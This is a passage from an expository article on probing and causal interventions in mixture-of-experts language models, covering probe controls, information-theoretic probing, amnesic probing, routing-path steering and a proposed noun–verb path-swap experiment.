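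Suppose a path probe scored 70% on an untrained Mixtral and 84% on the trained model. The 14-point gap would be evidence of training, but it might not reflect everything that training changed. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes of ELMo's second layer and of an untrained encoder had almost the same accuracy (96.6% and 96.3%) but very different selectivity (31.4 and 20.6). The ELMo probe apparently relied less on word identity. Researchers should therefore also test path probes of the trained and untrained models on words missing from the probes' training data, and retrain the probes on small samples.

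Comparison with an untrained model tests whether training as a whole made the paths informative. Antoine and colleagues ask a narrower question, about the routers. Gopinath and colleagues came closer to it by freezing a router at its random initial weights and training the rest of the model around it. They found that the router's choices still depended weakly on the category of the word, and suggest that the hidden states shifted during training relative to the router's fixed boundaries. If so, the other parts of the model learned to distinguish the categories, and the router only passed the distinction on. The random-router control separates what the routers learned from what the other parts learned in a model that has already been trained.

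A router may not need to learn such groupings. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which fixed random routers performed as well as trained ones or better. Gopinath and colleagues found that weakening the load-balancing penalty markedly strengthened the link between routing and word category but made the use of experts more uneven. Differences between models in how well paths predict tags may therefore partly reflect how strictly developers balanced the load rather than how much grammar the models learned.

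Finally, training can leave information in a model that its task didn't require. Belinkov describes experiments with models trained on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it was useless for the task. Probes could sometimes predict the property anyway. Fedzechkina and colleagues could predict nearly every attribute of an image almost perfectly from the hidden states of vision-language models, whether or not the question concerned it. So if a probe predicts tags more accurately from a trained model than from an untrained one, training made the tags easier to predict, but the model didn't necessarily need them.

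### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that information can't be what training adds to hidden states. Suppose that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different sentences or positions. With unlimited computation, one could then work back from the vectors R to the sentence S, so the vectors hold everything the sentence does about the tag T. They can't hold more, because BERT computes them from the sentence. Therefore

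I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The assumption that different sentences produce different hidden states is mild, since vectors with thousands of random coordinates practically never coincide. An untrained network would usually satisfy it too, so its hidden states would hold just as much information as a trained network's. In a left-to-right model, the same reasoning applies to the text up to the token. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe measures how much information a sentence carries about its tags, which is a property of the language and not of the model.

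They also reject the usual preference for simple probes. A probe's log loss gives a lower bound on the information,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − log loss

so the best probe, however large, gives the tightest bound. With large probes on English text, the uncertainty about a tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.64 with one learned vector per word form, 0.39 with fastText (word vectors that ignore context) and 0.23 with multilingual BERT. BERT's advantage over fastText was thus 0.16 bits, and in six of the 11 languages tested it had none. They concluded that parts of speech may not be a good label for studying the syntax in hidden states.

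The main reply is that what matters is how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues acknowledge this themselves but leave the definition to others. Usable information defines ease by the type of probe, and description length by the effort of learning. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define it by the amount of data. They compare how well a learner predicts tags with and without the hidden states after N examples:

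I_N(R → T) = H_N(T) − H_N(T | R)

Here H_N is the learner's average log loss on new tokens. The value starts at zero and approaches the ordinary mutual information as N grows, if the learner can represent the true relationship. For N between these extremes, the value can rise when a network processes the text, because processing can make a pattern easier to learn. The value can also be negative. When probes had few examples for a task of labelling grammatical relations, BERT's large vectors led them to overfit and predict worse than they would have with no input.

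On English tags, probes of random word vectors approached the results for fastText, but needed far more data. We would expect this if both kinds of vector identify the word but only fastText places similar words near each other. This difference also explains why the trained network's lead in Zhang and Bowman's results was larger when the probe had less training data.

The argument that hidden states keep all the information doesn't apply to routing paths, which can lose information about the tag. The assumptions almost settle how much tag information a perfect probe could find in hidden states, but they don't settle how much it could find in paths. A path probe's success is therefore more informative in this one respect, because it shows that some information about the tags survives expert selection, although this could still be information about which word the token was.

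### Grammatical categories or properties that go with them

Parts of speech correlate with many other properties of English words. Proper nouns have capital letters, many adverbs end in "-ly", and determiners are short and very common. A model could encode any of these properties without representing the part of speech itself.

A probe could assemble a category that the model itself doesn't represent as a unit. Hewitt and Liang noticed a possible case among their probes' errors. Their 1,000-unit probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the annotators had marked it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe combined the plural-looking "-s" with the signs of a name. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues disagree that this favours simple probes, since larger ones make fewer mistakes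 overall.

Testing on a different kind of text can expose such shortcuts. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. The probes did well on texts from the collections they were trained on but much worse on others, apparently because they relied on the language and topic of the texts. Researchers could test path probes similarly by training them on news and using them to tag telephone conversations, or by using them to tag text without capital letters. If accuracy on proper nouns fell sharply in lower-case text, the probe probably relied on capitals. But routing might also change in unfamiliar text, so a moderate drop would be hard to interpret.

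Control tasks can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would help a model solve a task directly. Hidden states from earlier positions in the chain helped more often, so a probe might only detect position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among hidden states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had detected more than position.

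One control for part-of-speech probes would be to shuffle the real tags among the occurrences of each word. The word "record" would keep its proportions of nouns and verbs, but the tags would no longer match the sentences. A path probe that uses only the word would do equally well on the real and shuffled tags, so any higher score on the real tags must come from context. Researchers could also swap tags between whole words that share an ending and capitalisation, to test whether a probe has learned more than spelling.

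Controls cannot rule out every correlate of part of speech, and some correlates are part of what defines the category. Jurafsky and Martin define parts of speech by neighbouring words and affixes, so a router that responds to "-ing" and to a preceding "the" is responding to grammatical evidence. The stronger claim that the router groups nouns together because they are nouns requires evidence that the same routing pattern holds across nouns with different endings, frequencies and topics, and disappears when the same words are used as verbs.

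### What a low score shows

Low probe accuracy doesn't show that a property is missing from the hidden states, although Belinkov notes that several early studies interpreted it that way. A high log loss means only that the lower bound on information is low, and the hidden states could contain much more information than the probe found.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues found that, for Basque, a probe left 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the part-of-speech tag when given fastText vectors and 0.36 bits when given BERT's. Under their assumptions, BERT's vectors identify the word, so they hold at least as much information about the tag as fastText's. The researchers therefore attribute BERT's worse score to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set.

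A model may also represent a distinction that probes capture poorly. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compared probes with the probabilities that models assign to paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Overall, the probabilities distinguished the sentences better than the probes did, though for some grammatical phenomena the probes did better in nearly all models. Either method alone would have underestimated how well the models could distinguish some phenomena.

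The 75% accuracy for OLMoE is just as hard to interpret. The small probe, the raw expert numbers or a lack of training data could have lowered it, or OLMoE's paths may contain less information about parts of speech than the other models' paths do.

Researchers can test whether low accuracy comes from the probe setup or from a lack of tag information in the path by changing one thing at a time. If accuracy rises with a larger probe, multi-hot input or more data, the original score underestimated how well the path predicts tags. They can also train the probe on a label that the path certainly contains, such as whether the router selected expert 5 in layer 10. If the probe can't learn this from raw expert numbers, the encoding or the probe is at fault. If it succeeds but tags remain hard to predict, the path is more likely to lack tag information, though the probe could have missed a more complicated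 pattern.

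## Whether grammatical differences in routing affect the model's output

Routing may differ between nouns and verbs without affecting the text the model writes. Probe accuracy can't rule this out, so researchers have to change the routing and see whether the output changes.

### Labels that a model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then probed the networks' sentence vectors for tense, using sentences in both tenses. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table shows the results for one of their LSTM networks, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

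| Label | Property varied in training | Property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have been useful. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on another task. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same kind of network from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A large language model learns its word vectors along with its other weights, so it has no such separate source of information.

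### Removing parts of speech from hidden states

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses part-of-speech information, by removing it from the hidden states and measuring how well the model still predicted words.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the tag from the hidden state.
2. Remove from every hidden state the directions that the classifier uses. For a single direction w, the new state is h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.
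3. Train a new classifier on the altered states and repeat, until no linear classifier does much better than always guessing the most common tag.

In the earlier example, the hidden state of "record" is (1, 2, −1) as a verb and (2, 0.5, 0) as a noun. A classifier with w = (1, −1, 0) separates them, with scores of −1 and 1.5. Removing the component along w gives (1.5, 1.5, −1) and (1.25, 1.25, 0), which both score 0. The third coordinate still distinguishes them, so a second round of removal is necessary.

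Any damage to the hidden states could hurt prediction, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting a masked word from its context.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4% | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
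| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5% | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Removing information about the 12 tags lowered BERT's score by 21 points more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses information closely tied to parts of speech. Removing information about where phrases start lowered the score by less than a point, although probes predicted it about as well as the tags. The result for 45 tags is harder to interpret, because it involves removing 675 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random also does great damage.

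Without the 12 tags, accuracy fell much more on determiners (from 82% to 17%) and conjunctions (from 78% to 4%) than on nouns (from 43% to 34%) and verbs (from 47% to 35%). BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate".

Elazar and colleagues caution that their method removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and that it also removes anything correlated with that information. As a check, they restored the correct tag and retrained the output layer, which raised accuracy to 66.5%. This suggests that the tag can make up for the damage, but it is also a strong hint about the hidden word, so the check can't show that nothing else was lost.

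With the word hidden, removing the tags at a single layer did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes could predict the tags accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a probe does best is therefore a poor guide to where the model uses the information.

### The causal role of a routing path

Grammatical differences in routing paths seem more likely to affect the model's output than those in hidden states. A probe can find the part-of-speech tag in a direction of the hidden state that later layers don't use. But if a router sends nouns and verbs to different experts, different parameters process them, so the path has a causal role by construction.

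Routing is guaranteed to play a role only within its own layer. Ye and colleagues leave open whether their split between information that does and doesn't affect routing carries over to the model's behaviour. The argument that grammatical differences in routing affect the output could fail if different experts do nearly the same work, or if the router responds to something that only correlates with the tag.

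Suppose the verb "record" goes through the earlier example layer with the noun's experts and weights, 0.62 for expert 3 and 0.38 for expert 1. Expert 3 outputs (0, 4, −2) for the verb, and suppose expert 1 outputs (2, 0, 0). The weighted sum is then (0.76, 2.48, −1.24) instead of the original (0.73, 1.08, 0.92). If all the experts gave the same output for this token, the choice of experts would not change the sum. A probe could still tell the noun from the verb perfectly, but the difference in routing would have no effect on the output.

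Real experts are not identical, but at many layers the model predicts nearly as well without most of the experts active for a token. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed up to seven of the eight active experts in OLMoE, one layer at a time. At the five layers they tested between the first and the tenth, removing seven raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by at most 8%. At the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431, which lowers that probability by 35%. Statistics such as how often the router selects an expert did not reliably predict which experts mattered for a token in any of the three models they tested.

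An average can hide large effects on a few tokens. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced a token's experts at one layer with 32 other sets of the same size, chosen from experts the router scored highly. They measured the probability of the next token in correct solutions to mathematics problems. At the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the alternative sets gave the next token an average probability above 90% for 79% of tokens, and for these the best set raised the probability only from 99.6% to 99.8%. For the 7% of tokens where the average was 50% or less, the best set raised the probability from 40% to 61%. The choice of experts can therefore matter a lot where the next token is uncertain, so a test of whether grammatical differences in routing affect the output should include such cases.

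Some of routing's influence is not specific to which experts the router selects. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, ran the same questions through a model with and without a worked example in the prompt. They split the resulting change in each layer's output into two parts:

routing part = Σ (gᵢ′ − gᵢ) Eᵢ(h)

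content part = Σ gᵢ′ (Eᵢ(h′) − Eᵢ(h))

Here g and h are the gate weights and hidden state without the worked example, and g′ and h′ are those with it. The routing part keeps the hidden state fixed and changes only the weights, including those of newly selected experts. Adding the routing part at every MoE layer changed the model's top choice of next token in 3.1 to 4.0% of cases across three models. Random noise of the same size produced 58 to 74% as many changes, so more than half of the routing part's effect could come from disturbing the hidden state in any direction. The content part's effect depended far more on its direction.

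### When a readable label doesn't explain the effect

A router might send verbs to a particular expert because words like "the" often follow them. Prepositions also come before "the", so the expert may specialize in words with a similar likely next word rather than in verbs. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that we shouldn't expect similarity between router logits to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

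Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) separated these possibilities for a different label in *RouteVerify*. They had nine MoE models judge whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. In the eight models they probed, a linear probe on the router logits distinguished correct steps from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88. They then replaced the router logits on one solution with those recorded on another and measured the margin M, the model's log-probability of answering "incorrect" minus that of answering "correct".

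In all nine models, replacing the logits at all layers across the whole step shifted the margins towards the label of the solution that supplied the logits. Disruption alone can produce this pattern, so the shift doesn't prove that routing carries the model's judgment. Suppose the margin is −2 on a correct step and +2 on a wrong one. If replacing the logits halves the margin regardless of which solution supplies them, the margins become −1 and +1, each closer to the other label.

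Du and colleagues therefore kept one solution fixed and compared two replacements:

D = M(with routing from a wrong step) − M(with routing from a correct step)

In the example of mere disruption, both replacements give the same margin, so D is zero. In the actual experiment, replacing the routing at all layers gave a clearly positive D in only one of the nine models, gpt-oss-20b. Replacing the hidden state at just one layer instead gave a positive D in eight models, so the test could detect an effect. In most of these models, the label was predictable from routing and routing affected the answer, but there was little sign that the label produced the effect. Parts of speech might behave differently, but a path probe and a disruptive swap can't show whether they do.

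### Forcing tokens onto chosen paths

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced tokens onto chosen paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B. To build a path, they ran example tokens through the model and, at each layer, picked the expert that most often had the highest score. While the model generated text, they added a fixed bias to that expert's logit. The router still chose the other seven experts, and every expert received its usual input.

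Colons take different paths in code, in clock times and before lists. In Python, a colon can introduce a type, as in "total: int". Steering such colons onto the clock-time path raised the share of digits in the generated text from 0.087 to 0.792, while a random path with the same bias gave 0.018. On the clock-time path, the model replaced types with strings such as "188108824081", which are numeric but not valid times.

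The bias also applied to the tokens that the model generated after the colon. A further experiment shows how much this matters.

| Generation steps with the bias | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| First only | 0.21 |
| First four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

Once the model has written a digit, more digits become likely, so a small initial effect can grow. Steering only the first step more than doubles the share of digits, but most of the full effect depends on continued steering.

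Steering towards a topic hardly changed the text. Athmaram and colleagues built a routing path for religion from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts. English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as on a random path, but their probability rose only from 0.12% to 0.83%. A path for money raised the probability of money words 3.6-fold, but their share of the text stayed near 1%, no higher than with a random path. The researchers suggest that topic words don't reinforce themselves as digits do. Of nine topics, only religion and money responded strongly.

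The bias affects which expert the router selects and also raises the chosen expert's gate weight to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for the top expert normally. At a bias of 6, the chosen expert already ranked first at every steered layer, but raising the bias to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457. Much of the effect therefore comes from giving one expert almost all the weight.

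To separate the two, the researchers set the religion experts' weights directly. At a weight of 0.42, religion words were still 3.45 times as likely as without steering, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.44 to 9.82, and the effect was not significant on a second word list. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts did not raise the probability of religion words at any weight. So the expert's identity matters, but the evidence at ordinary weights is much weaker than the headline figures suggest.

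Results on other models were also weaker. Steering towards religion gave 3.2 times the probability obtained with random paths in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The clock-time path at first had no effect on OLMoE. This model doesn't rescale its gate weights to sum to one, so the bias more than doubled their total. Holding the total at its normal level raised the share of digits from 0.04 to 0.28, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

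The researchers also removed single experts that the model had selected on its own for religion or clock times. This did not reliably do more harm than removing a comparable expert. Forcing a path can change the output, but it is unclear how far the model relies on such paths in ordinary use. The colon experiment doesn't test the effect of part of speech, since the tag never changes.

### What single experts do

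Ternovtsii and Bilak tested something closer to grammar by steering their small cosine-routed models towards single experts. Steering towards an expert for auxiliary verbs such as "was" and "had" raised the probability of such words by 14%, and the probability increased on 75% of 20 prompts. Some other categories showed much larger effects, with a median increase of 321% for time words. Steering worked comparably well with ordinary linear routers.

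These results concern the next word, whereas a part-of-speech probe predicts the tag of the current one. An expert that makes "was" more likely may have most of its effect at the preceding subject, which is usually a noun or pronoun. The experts are also unusually simple, because each reads one direction of the hidden state and writes to one direction.

Blocking one expert for place names lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. This control is weak because a random expert among 1,024 is rarely active. More convincingly, rewriting a geographic expert's output vector lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on unrelated ones.

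Researchers disagree about whether experts in larger models have such clear roles. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or continuing a phrase after "and". One language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert, and a second model used the description to pick out texts on which the expert was active. For most descriptions, the second model's F1 score was above 0.8.

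*RouterInterp* instead describes each expert as a collection of unrelated specialities. One expert, for example, responds to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs". For each expert, the researchers took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. This produced about 11 groups per expert on average. An expert with a single speciality would have one group, and random assignment would give about 17.

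When *RouterInterp* tested the earlier method of describing experts, it scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The scores aren't comparable, though, because the original test had equal numbers of active and inactive examples and the new one had 15 active examples in every 100. If a share q of the examples is active, always answering "active" gives

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

which is 0.67 in the original test and 0.26 in the new one. The original test also used the texts on which each expert had the strongest effect. An expert could have one dominant task in those texts and many minor ones elsewhere, so both accounts may be partly right.

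*The Expert Strikes Back* also offers causal evidence. In most test sentences written to suit an expert's description, that expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected word. But OLMoE activates only eight experts per layer, so reaching the top eight requires little more than being selected. The measure adds up each expert's direct contribution without removing any expert, so it can't show whether other experts would compensate if one were removed.

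If experts have many unrelated roles, disabling a "verb expert" would disrupt more than verbs. A cleaner test would change the whole routing path of a single word.

### Swapping the paths of a noun and a verb

No published study appears to have tested whether the part-of-speech information in a path affects the output. The comparison in *RouteVerify* suggests a way to test this. Researchers would log the paths that "record" takes in many sentences, then rerun "They want a record" while forcing "record" to follow a path from one of its verb uses. All other tokens would keep their normal routing.

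The outcome to measure is the next word. A verb is often followed by its object, as in "record the concert", and a noun by a preposition, as in "record of the meeting". The margin could be

M = log P(next word is a determiner) − log P(next word is a preposition)

The noun must also receive the path of another noun use, from a different sentence. The quantity of interest is then

D = M(noun with a verb's path) − M(noun with another noun's path)

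The table gives two invented outcomes.

| Path imposed on the noun "record" | M, outcome A | M, outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Another noun use | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| A verb use | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| D | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The verb's path raises the margin by 1.5 in both outcomes. In A, this increase depends on the path coming from a verb, whereas in B almost any foreign path has the same effect. Without the second noun, researchers would mistake the effect of disruption in B for an effect of grammar.

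To avoid the gate-weight problem, researchers should give the imposed experts the weights of the noun's own experts, with the largest weight going to the expert that ranked highest in the verb's path. They should also replace the hidden state at one layer with one from a verb use. If this replacement changes the margin in the expected direction but imposing the verb's path doesn't, the test is sensitive enough and the grammatical information reaches the output by another route.

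The test sentences also need careful design, because if every verb comes after "to" and every noun after "a", the path may reflect the previous word instead of the part of speech. Verbs should also follow "they" and "can", and nouns should also follow adjectives and possessives, with topics matched between the two groups. The experiment should cover many ambiguous words, such as "answer", "walk" and "play", and include contexts where the next word is uncertain. The effect may be small, since removing part-of-speech information from BERT affected nouns and verbs much less than function words.

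A positive D would show that the grammatical difference in routing can affect the output, but not that accurate prediction depends on it. To test that, researchers could adapt amnesic probing by finding the directions that separate nouns from verbs and removing them from the router's input only, so that the experts still receive the full hidden state. If prediction worsened no more than when random directions were removed from the same input, it would not depend on this grammatical information in the routing, even if forcing a verb's path onto a noun changes the output.
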